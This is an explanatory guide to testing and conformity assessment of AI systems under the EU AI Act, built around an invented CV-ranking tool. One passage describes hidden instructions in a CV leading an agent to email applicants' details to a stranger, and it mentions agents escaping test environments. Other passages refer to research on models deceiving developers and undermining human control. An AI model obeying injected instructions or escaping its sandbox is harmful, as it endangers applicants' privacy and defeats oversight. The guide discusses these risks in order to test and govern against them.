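A language model may give different answers to the same request, even when engineers choose the settings that make its answers vary least. To measure this, the company sends 1,000 applications through the tool twice without changing anything. Suppose the label changes for 28 of them, or 2.8%.

The company then repeats its layout test and finds that 4.0% of applications get a different label when the CV is in two columns. Since 2.8% would have changed anyway, layout probably accounts for only about 1.2 percentage points. The company should still compare the full 4.0% with its 2% limit, which means the system fails, because an applicant who loses an interview to random variation is no better off than one who loses it because of a two-column CV.

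One remedy is to score each CV five times and use the majority result. Suppose an application gets the label "interview" in 70% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least three of five give that label is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The result is more stable, but the company pays for five requests per CV. The method doesn't help with an application that gets each label half the time. The company could mark such cases as uncertain and have a recruiter read them without seeing the score.

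### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose the supplier releases a new version, and the company tests it on the same 2,000 applications as the old one. Each version agrees with the recruiters' panel on 1,840 applications, or 92%. But the new version gets 90 applications wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 90 of the old one's errors.

So 180 applicants, or 9%, get a different label. Random variation would explain only about 56 of these changes. If many of the 90 new errors are wrong rejections of people over 60, the tool has become worse in a way the overall figure does not show. The company therefore needs to compare the versions applicant by applicant and group by group before it switches.

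A supplier might also change something, such as a safety filter, without announcing it. To detect this, the company can send the same 100 applications through the tool every day and investigate when more labels change than usual. It first has to run this check for a few weeks to learn how many labels usually change.

Fixing the model version in the contract only delays the problem, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal under Article 93. A company that has already tested a second model could switch much faster, though it would also need complete evidence for the tool running on that model.

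### When the model can act

Suppose the company later lets the model open links in CVs, search the web and email applicants. Checking the final ranking would no longer be enough, because two versions of the tool could produce the same ranking even though one had retrieved information about applicants' religion or health from their social media pages. The engineers need a list of permitted actions and a record of every action the tool takes, and they should count forbidden actions as failures even when the ranking is good.

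Long tasks also need testing from start to finish. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), assuming errors are independent and the agent never corrects them.

Besides raising an applicant's score, hidden instructions in a CV could now get the agent to email the other applicants' details to a stranger. The company should test this with invented applicants and an email server that cannot send external messages. It should first check that the agent can't leave the test environment, because the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were in test environments too.

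## Deciding whose test results can be relied on

The CV-ranking company may soon have test results from its own engineers, its model supplier and an outside laboratory. The Act does not rank these sources. The company may use results from any of them under internal control, and an authority that later reads the technical documentation has to decide how far to rely on each result.

### Questions to ask about a test report

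Suppose an outside laboratory tests the tool on 500 applications and reports 91% agreement with a panel of recruiters. An assessor could ask seven questions about the report:

| Question | Answer in the report | What the assessor makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | Two of the laboratory's engineers | Neither has worked in recruitment |
| On which version? | Version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint | Customers now have 3.4, so the company must explain the changes |
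| With what access? | The complete tool, but not the model's parameters | The test covers the file reader but could miss a hidden flaw in the model |
| By what method? | Random applications from four customers | All four recruit for office jobs |
| With what uncertainty? | 88.2% to 93.2% | The tool may be below the company's 90% threshold |
| Who paid? | The company, at a fixed price | The price did not depend on the result, but other laboratories may have tested the tool too |
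| Could somebody repeat it? | The laboratory kept the applications and labels | Yes, as long as version 3.2 still runs |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so an authority can check whether customers have the version that the laboratory tested. This does not work for a language model that runs on a supplier's servers, because the company using the model never has the file. The test report can then identify the model only by the supplier's version name and the date of the test.

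Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that repeating a test may also require access to the model's parameters, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Manufacturers usually pay for the tests of their own products, and that alone doesn't make a result wrong. Withholding unfavourable results can mislead an assessor more. Suppose a recruitment tool really agrees with recruiters 89% of the time, and each laboratory tests it on its own sample of 500 applications. One laboratory has about a 26% chance of reporting 90% agreement or more. If the manufacturer hires four laboratories and shows only the best result, the chance that this result is 90% or more rises to about 70%. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every test the manufacturer commissioned.

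A test by the company's own engineers can be better evidence than an outside one, because the engineers know where the tool is weak and can examine parts of it that outside testers never see. But they also have more reason to stop looking for faults once the tool passes.

### What accreditation attests

An assessor who can't judge a laboratory can check whether it is accredited, which means an accreditation body has examined its competence for particular tasks. Each EU country has at most one national accreditation body.

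Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, attests that a laboratory is competent and impartial and can produce valid results with the methods in its scope. The laboratory must validate any method it develops itself and evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. Before it reports a pass or a fail, it must also agree with the customer on a decision rule for how uncertainty affects the verdict. Such a rule would have settled whether the tool passed the layout test, where two defensible calculations gave opposite answers.

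ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine whether something meets requirements, often using professional judgement. An inspector could check that the stop button works and that the technical documentation is complete. The 2012 edition classifies these bodies by independence. A type A body must be independent of everyone involved, while types B and C can belong to the company that made the product, so an assessor should check the body's type.

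ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products. The certifier evaluates a product against a published scheme, and someone who took no part in the evaluation decides whether to grant the certificate. The certifier must not have designed the product or advised the company on it. Such a certificate would cover the CV-ranking tool itself, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the company manages AI.

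Accreditation under any of the three doesn't establish that a tool complies with the Act or that a test suits the claim. For example, a laboratory can competently measure a tool's agreement with recruiters even if the recruiters choose badly.

This system is hard to apply to AI. A chemist can check an instrument with a piece of steel whose carbon content another institute has certified, but nobody sells a set of CVs with certified right answers. In the earlier example, two panels of recruiters agreed on only 93% of applications. If an institute published a reference set, developers might soon train on it. A secret set would stay useful for longer, but outsiders could not check its answers.

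ISO/IEC documents on AI testing also leave many choices to the tester, so two accredited laboratories could follow the same document and get different results. In other fields, laboratories find such differences through proficiency testing, where they all test the same item and compare results. Five laboratories could test the same claim about one CV-ranking tool, which would probably reveal more than another general standard would.

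The test object may also change, whereas a steel sample will have the same carbon content next month. The language-model version of the CV-ranking tool changed 2.8% of its labels between two identical runs, and the supplier may withdraw the model before a second laboratory can test it.

### Accredited tests that exist today

Accredited testing exists for a few narrow tasks. The American laboratory iBeta holds ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for testing whether fakes such as photographs and masks can fool a biometric system, using the method in ISO/IEC 30107-3. A provider of face-identification software could use such a test as evidence of resistance to fakes, but not of accuracy in a stadium crowd. The EU's cybersecurity scheme EUCC also relies on accredited laboratories and certifiers, but it covers IT products in general.

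The CV-ranking company has fewer options. No laboratory can be accredited yet for the Act's European standards on accuracy and bias, because JTC 21 has not finished them. A laboratory could seek accreditation for an existing ISO/IEC method or for one of its own. Accreditation bodies publish each laboratory's scope, and the company should look for the exact method there, because a laboratory that advertises "ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation" may hold it for unrelated work, such as testing batteries.

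### Outside results that the Act mentions

The Act most clearly recognises results from regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which an authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time before it is sold. Under Article 57, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take this report "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

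The sandbox exit report does not create a presumption of conformity, and it covers only the version and the questions that the authority examined. The CV-ranking company has no notified body assessment for the report to speed up, so the report would help mainly if an authority questioned the tool later. The company may also struggle to get a sandbox place in time, because the 2026 amendment gave member states longer to set up their sandboxes.

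Article 60 lets the provider of an Annex III system test it on real cases outside a sandbox for up to six months, which can be extended once. The market surveillance authority must approve the test plan, but where national law allows tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Approval is therefore only weak evidence that the test is well designed, and it gives no reason to think the results are right.

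Applicants must give informed consent, and the employer must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's output. Asking for consent can distort the result, because if older applicants refuse more often, the test will include even fewer of the people for whom the tool already does worse. The company should record how many people in each age group refused. The amendment also added Article 60a, which covers real-world tests of AI in products that fall under Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles.

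Union testing facilities, which the Commission designates under Article 84, test AI systems for authorities and give them technical advice. The CV-ranking company can't order a test there, but an authority that doubts its 92% figure could ask a facility for help. Some EU-funded testing and experimentation facilities do serve companies, in fields such as health care and manufacturing, but their results have no special legal status.

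Under Article 39, a body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. The agreement matters only when the Act requires a notified body's certificate. A provider can put a foreign laboratory's report in its technical documentation even if the laboratory's country has no such agreement.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

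Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how outside testing works in practice. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. The foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* puts the total at more than 100 participants from 10 industries.

Each application had to use at least one large language model or a model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. It had to be in use or intended for use, so prototypes did not qualify. The testers had to come from a different organisation and test the application itself, not just the model or the paperwork.

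Choosing what to test was often the hardest part. According to TechNode Global, IMDA found that risks depend on the industry, culture, language and organisation, and that it was hard to narrow them down to specific tests. IMDA recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. For the CV-ranking tool, a firm that knows language models but not recruitment might not think to test how the tool treats career breaks.

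The organisers also found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to an article on the website of EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Relying on experts makes outside testing slower and more expensive, and two experts may disagree. The pilot could not show how often experts disagree, because it paired applications with testers rather than having several firms test the same application.

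One of its aims was to lay a foundation for possible accreditation programmes. A successor that opened on 7 July 2025 continues the work, as OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The external testers in Singapore examined applications that were already in use or nearly so. Testing at that stage may be too late for the most advanced general-purpose models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to have the same access as the developer's employees.

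Anthropic announced a version of this on 15 October 2026. Six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received desks, company computers and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in AI models and to be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company they evaluate.

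Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026). Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, but those at the middle level do not. Only METR has the highest level so far. Anthropic cannot block METR's findings, but it can require METR to cut information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. EconoTimes points out that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may disclose that there were cuts and whether it thinks they were justified.

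METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's reasoning.

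On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes other terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
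|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to in-house risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Limits on publication | Cuts in fixed categories | Cuts of confidential information, and restrictions on using what employees say | Cuts of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

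Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not ask for a finding to be cut just because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

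Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of OpenAI's earlier pledge of employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable.

Evaluators with better access may still lack independence. Gyges (2026) notes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR discloses these ties, which helps readers judge its work. However, Anthropic can still end its arrangement with METR, whereas it could not end oversight by a regulator with its own legal powers.

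Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators also lack settled ways to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control, so it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' claims. If this is right, publishing the evidence matters even more, because other researchers have no standard method for checking a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

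None of this is a conformity assessment under the Act, but the CV-ranking company could borrow some of the terms. Its contract with a laboratory could set the grounds for cuts before the test starts and let the laboratory disclose any access the company refused.

### The limits of a notified body's certificate

A notified body has legal duties that these evaluators lack, but it can still check less than buyers assume before issuing a certificate. The best-known example is *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case before the EU's Court of Justice. Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany in 2008. The French manufacturer, which later became insolvent, had filled them with cheap industrial silicone. Schmitt sued the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, for EUR 40,000.

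TÜV Rheinland had assessed the manufacturer's quality system and visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It had never examined the business records or had the implants tested. Schmitt argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the manufacturer was using the wrong silicone.

The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the notified body's role was meant to protect patients, and that national law determines when a body must pay them compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by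 other women.

The ruling interpreted an old directive on medical devices. EU device law is now stricter and requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones. The Act also requires the notified body to run its own tests when the provider's fall short. This duty goes further than what the Court described, but it helps only if the body has a reason to doubt the provider's tests.

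Suppose the stadium provider submits a good face-identification model for assessment and then sells a cheaper one that produces more false matches. The test reports are accurate for the submitted model, so the notified body issues a certificate. A court following *Schmitt* would expect the body to act if several stadiums complained about false matches, but might not expect it to search for the switch unprompted.

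The certificate is good evidence about the model that the notified body assessed. Before relying on it, the stadium should compare its model's fingerprint with the one in the assessment report and test the system on a few hundred of its own images. The stadium should send any suspicious results to both the provider and the notified body, because the body then has evidence it can't ignore.

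## Declaring conformity and keeping the declaration valid

An employer that buys the CV-ranking tool relies on the provider's declaration, because the tool comes without a certificate from a notified body. An authority can ask for the technical documentation behind that declaration. The provider should therefore finish the documentation before signing.

### Assembling the technical documentation

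Annex IV of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces in full, has nine points. Most of the test evidence belongs under four of them:

- Point 2 covers how the company built and tested the tool, including the test data, metrics, logs, and dated and signed reports.
- Point 3 covers the tool's abilities and limits, including its accuracy for specific groups of people.
- Point 4 covers why the metrics suit this tool.
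- Point 7 covers the standards that the company applied.

Point 2 also requires the company to describe its trade-offs. If it gave up two points of agreement with the recruiters' panel to get a version that reads two-column CVs reliably, it explains that here.

Point 7 asks for a detailed description of the provider's own solutions "where no such harmonised standards have been applied". A company that follows only EN 18286, the cited standard on quality management, still needs to include this description, because EN 18286 doesn't cover accuracy, bias or cybersecurity, and Article 11 requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance with everything in Section 2. For each requirement, the company should name either a cited standard or its own solution.

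Small mid-caps, the next size up from small and medium-sized firms, can also use the simplified form for those firms, and notified bodies must accept it. The European Union also made the quality management duty proportionate to a provider's size, but providers must still keep the degree of rigour needed for their systems to comply.

### One page from the CV-ranking file

This is the page on accuracy, for a version that uses the company's own model. All the entries are invented.

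| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | Article 15(1), appropriate accuracy |
| Claim | Version 4.0 agrees with a panel of recruiters on at least 90% of applications for office jobs |
| Reason for the metrics | Employers want to find the people whom recruiters would interview; recall shows how many of them the tool misses |
| Method | ISO/IEC TS 4213, which the Commission has not cited |
| Result | 1,840 of 2,000 (92.0%), with a 95% interval of 90.7% to 93.1% if the applications are independent; recall 75%, precision 83% |
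| Signature | Head of testing, 6 September 2027 |
| Limits | Only office jobs; only 50 applicants over 60, with 82% agreement; no photographed CVs; no evidence of how well people do the job |
| Further evidence | A second panel agreed with the first on 93%; still missing are a larger test with older applicants and a reason for accepting 75% recall |

The tool passes its 90% threshold, but the last row shows that the company isn't ready to sign. It can collect the missing evidence, change the tool, or narrow the claim. Narrowing the claim is often quickest. Removing nurses and lorry drivers from the brochure takes an afternoon, whereas testing the tool on their applications could take months. The company can't simply exclude older applicants, though, because telling employers not to use the tool for people over 60 would leave those applicants to a separate process, which could itself be age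 discrimination.

### Signing, marking and registering

Suppose the company fills the gaps, completes the Annex VI assessment, and is ready to sign on 17 January 2028. Under Annex V, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the declaration must identify the tool unambiguously. The company should therefore give the version number as well as the product name, so that someone reading the declaration in 2030 can tell which software it covers.

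Article 47 requires the provider to state that the system meets the requirements in Section 2, but Annex V requires a statement that the system conforms with the whole Regulation. If a system processes personal data, as the CV-ranking tool does, the declaration must also state that it complies with EU data protection law. None of the company's accuracy or robustness tests supports that statement, so someone who knows data protection law has to check it before the managing director signs.

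Under Article 47 of the EU AI Act, the declaration must be in a language that authorities in each country of sale can easily understand. If other EU laws also require a declaration, the company writes a single one that covers all the laws. It must also include a copy in the technical documentation, as required by point 8 of Annex IV.

The provider then adds the digital CE marking. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, so the stadium's face-identification system might have a number but the CV-ranking tool won't.

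Finally, the company registers itself and the tool in the EU database under Article 49. The entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, so competitors, journalists and rejected applicants can look up the accuracy figures. A public authority that uses the tool, such as the city council hiring trainees, must also register its use.

### Claims that the evidence supports

Sales staff will want something shorter than the declaration. These are three claims they might write, with versions that the evidence supports:

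| Overclaim | Supported statement |
|---|---|
| "AI Act certified" | "We assessed version 4.0 ourselves under Annex VI of the EU AI Act and declared its conformity on 17 January 2028. No notified body took part." |
| "Bias-free" | "In a test of version 4.0 on 2,000 applications for office jobs, the tool selected 20% of men and 16% of women. It found 75% of the suitable applicants of each sex, as judged by our panel of recruiters. Results for other groups are in the instructions." |
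| "ISO 42001 compliant, therefore AI Act compliant" | "Our AI management system has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, whose scope we publish. The certificate does not cover the tool's compliance with the AI Act, which we declare separately." |

No amount of testing could support the claim "bias-free". The company tested certain groups, using one panel's labels and one cut-off. A different panel or a shorter list could have produced a gap between the groups.

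The claims that evidence supports are less attractive, and a competitor may well keep using the shorter ones. But sales materials help define the tool's intended purpose, so a careless brochure can create a duty that the company has no evidence of meeting. Employers who ask for the evidence behind "bias-free" will also quickly learn which suppliers have it.

### When old evidence stops being enough

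A declaration made under internal control has no expiry date. But Article 47(4) requires the company to keep it up to date, and some changes require a new assessment.

Under Article 43(4), a provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this applies even if the current customer keeps using the modified system. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with Section 2 or modify its intended purpose.

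It is unclear what "affect" means here. Recital 128 of the AI Act covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The binding definition is narrower because it requires an actual effect. Neither text specifies whether an improvement counts. If improvements counted, the company would need a new assessment whenever an unplanned repair made the file reader better, which would discourage it from fixing faults.

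The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency, covers assessment after such a change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, covers substantial modification and the AI value chain.

The company can avoid much of the uncertainty by planning changes before the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after the sale, Article 43(4) expressly excludes changes from counting as substantial modifications if they were determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Providers of other systems should benefit too, because the definition of a substantial modification is limited to changes "not foreseen or planned".

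A plan needs to be more specific than "We will regularly improve the model." The company could write that it will retrain the model twice a year on newly labelled applications, without adding new kinds of input, and release a version only if agreement is at least 90% and recall has not fallen for any age group. Annex IV requires signed test reports on such planned changes too, so the company should test the retraining on older data and show that these limits would block bad versions.

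When a company builds a tool on a supplier's language model, the supplier's updates can change the tool even if the company's engineers do nothing. In the earlier example, a new version changed 180 of 2,000 labels while overall agreement stayed at 92%. The company can plan for new versions of the same model, within fixed limits. It could hardly claim to have planned a switch to another supplier if its file contained no tests of that supplier's model.

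Customers can also make a substantial modification. An employer that retrains the tool on its own past hires, in a way the company didn't plan, may become the provider of the modified tool under Article 25 and need its own assessment.

Drift occurs when the applicants or the jobs change but the software doesn't. Article 43(4) doesn't require a new assessment in this case, because nobody has modified the tool. But the tool may no longer be accurate enough, and the provider would then have to correct it under Article 20. A provider that checks only for modifications would miss this loss of accuracy.

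A notified body's certificate expires after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, but the body can extend it after a reassessment. The company should also note when its ISO/IEC 42001 and cybersecurity certificates expire, and check whether the Commission has replaced or withdrawn any cited standard it relies on.

### A rule for retesting

The CV-ranking company could adopt a rule with three triggers, any of which leads to a full retest:

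- In a quarterly check of 500 recent applications, the tool agrees with a panel on fewer than 450.
- People over 60 make up more than 20% of an employer's applicants.
- A new version changes more than 20 labels on the 2,000 reference applications.

For the quarterly check, the company draws applications at random from the whole ranking, and recruiters label them without seeing the scores. If the true rate of agreement is still 92%, the chance of fewer than 450 agreements is about 5%, so the company should expect a false alarm roughly every five years. If the rate has dropped to 88%, each check has about a 90% chance of detecting the drop.

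The 20% limit comes from the accuracy test, where the tool was right about 92.3% of younger applicants and 82% of those over 60. If s is the share of applicants over 60, the expected agreement is:

92.3% − 10.3% × s

This falls below 90% when s exceeds about 22%. The company sets the trigger slightly lower because it based the 82% on only 50 people.

The limit of 20 changed labels in 2,000, or 1%, is a judgement. It is low enough to catch a release that treats some applicants differently without changing the average. A language model would need a higher limit, because in the earlier example 2.8% of its labels changed between identical runs.

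If the share of people over 60 stays at 2.5%, the quarterly sample will contain only about a dozen of them. The company therefore needs a separate, larger sample of older applicants at least once a year. If the tool fails any of these checks, the company's own rule requires it to find out whether the tool breaks the law, since a failed check doesn't prove that it does.

### Monitoring and reporting after the sale

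The quarterly check would form part of the post-market monitoring system that Article 72 requires. The European Commission's *Article 72* page describes a system that actively collects and analyses data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, so the provider can evaluate whether the tool still complies with Section 2. The company therefore cannot rely on complaints alone and, where relevant, must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems, such as a chatbot that interviews the applicants the tool ranks highest.

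The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the company needs it before the first sale. The 2026 amendment replaced a planned compulsory template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union said in recital 41 that this would let providers tailor monitoring to their organisations. The change may also make different providers' results harder to compare.

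Much of the data belongs to employers, who mostly learn about the people they interview. If 95% of interviewed applicants turn out to be suitable, the company still can't tell how many suitable people were ranked near the bottom of the list. The contract should therefore let the company sample low-ranked applications, as far as data protection law allows.

The company must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the tool and the incident, and usually within 15 days. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the time limit can start on the day the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the company should require employers to tell it immediately.

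The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A CV-ranking tool that discriminates in six countries could count as one.

Suppose an employer reports that the tool selected 10% of minority applicants and 20% of everyone else. This isn't necessarily a serious incident, because the definition requires an infringement of the law and an employer can sometimes justify indirect discrimination. No court will decide that question within the two or 15 days allowed for reporting. But Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and a company with strong signs of discrimination would be wise to send one. The European Commission published draft guidance and a draft reporting template in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

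After reporting, the company must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Article 73 requires it to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The company can protect the evidence by saving the faulty version, its settings and its logs before changing anything.

### Systems that were already on the market

A competitor that started selling earlier may have none of these duties, because Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. For an Annex III system, a single lawful sale on 1 December 2027 could be enough to qualify for this exemption.

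The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. An employer that uses an exempt tool would therefore not have to meet its own duties under the Act, such as telling applicants about the tool. The Act's prohibitions still apply, as do data protection and non-discrimination law.

Article 111 doesn't define a significant change in design or explain how it differs from a substantial modification. Recital 39 is inconsistent, stating first that the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", and then that a "significant" change ends it. These two tests give very different results for software with monthly releases. Replacing the scoring model with a supplier's language model would probably end the exemption, while correcting an on-screen spelling mistake surely would not. Adding a new file reader falls somewhere in between.

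The rule protects companies from having to redesign products they have already sold, which is a reasonable aim. For software it has a bad side effect, because a provider can stay exempt by leaving an old design unchanged even when it knows how to improve it. The CV-ranking company could move its first sale up to November 2027 to get the exemption, but it would gain little if it plans to change the model often.

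### How an authority can contest the declaration

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes enforcement of the Act as a hybrid in which national authorities are responsible for AI systems and some tasks are centralised. A rejected applicant could prompt an inquiry into the CV-ranking tool. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises the right to complain to a market surveillance authority and the right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems.

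Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the provider must give the authority full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. The authority can see source code only if it makes a reasoned request, it needs the code to assess conformity, and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Authorities can also run their own tests. The EU's general law on market surveillance lets them acquire products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. An official could open an account as an invented employer, upload the same CVs in several formats and compare the scores. If an equality body can't tell from the documents whether discrimination occurred, Article 77 lets it ask the authority to organise a test.

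Suppose the official finds that 9% of scanned CVs get a different label from the originals. The company's file reports 1.2% for two-column CVs and lists scanned CVs as untested. The company can't use its 1.2% figure as a defence, because it covers a different format. The official may also point out that the company knew it hadn't tested scanned CVs. Recording limits honestly carries that risk, but a company that falsely claimed to have tested every format could also be fined for misleading the authority.

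If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a tool presents a risk, it evaluates whether the tool complies with the whole Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds non-compliance must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. That is hardly enough time to relabel data, retrain a model and test it, so the company should keep an earlier version that it can restore and a way to switch off individual functions, such as reading scans.

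If the company does not act in time, the authority can restrict the tool in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take suitable measures too, so one country's tests can end sales throughout the EU.

An authority can sometimes act against an AI tool without testing it. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists formal faults, including a missing or incorrect declaration, no CE marking, no registration and unavailable technical documentation. If the company doesn't correct these faults when given the chance, the authority must restrict or withdraw the tool, even if it works perfectly.

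The maximum fine for most breaches is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two. If the CV-ranking company has a turnover of EUR 8 million, it risks at most EUR 240,000. The amendment extended the lower limit to small mid-caps. It also added fines for breaching Article 25(2) and (4), which the company can cite if a model supplier refuses to sign the required agreement. For a small company, losing the right to sell its only product would usually be worse than the fine.

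The AI Office has its own powers over the systems it supervises, including those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, make a company's commitments legally binding and impose daily penalties until the company complies. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, which may become a useful guide to what evidence is good enough.

No such decision on a high-risk system's test evidence can exist yet, because the requirements don't apply to any system before 2 December 2027. Until the first cases, neither providers nor their lawyers can know whether an authority would accept 92% agreement and 75% recall as "appropriate".

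### When a compliant system still presents a risk

Under Article 82, a provider may have to change a high-risk system that complies with the Act if the system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest.

Suppose the CV-ranking tool meets every requirement, and 60% of the large employers in one region buy it. The tool gives slightly low scores to people returning to work after a long illness, and because so many employers use it, the same people repeatedly miss out on interviews. Each employer's results look acceptable on their own, and the company's tests measured one vacancy at a time, so neither would show this pattern.

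The European Commission's *Article 82* requires the authority to first evaluate the tool and consult the national body that protects the fundamental rights concerned. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk from every copy on the EU market. The Commission reviews the measure and decides whether it is justified.

Providers can fairly object that Article 82 makes compliance less valuable, since a company could follow every cited standard, pass every test and still have to redesign its product. The case for the rule is that standards and tests cover only the risks somebody thought of, and regulators can't let a known harm continue until a committee revises a standard. The Commission's review gives providers some protection against an authority that uses the article because it dislikes a product. The article doesn't treat the company as having broken the Act, so the company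 shouldn't be fined for the risk itself, though it could be fined for ignoring the order.
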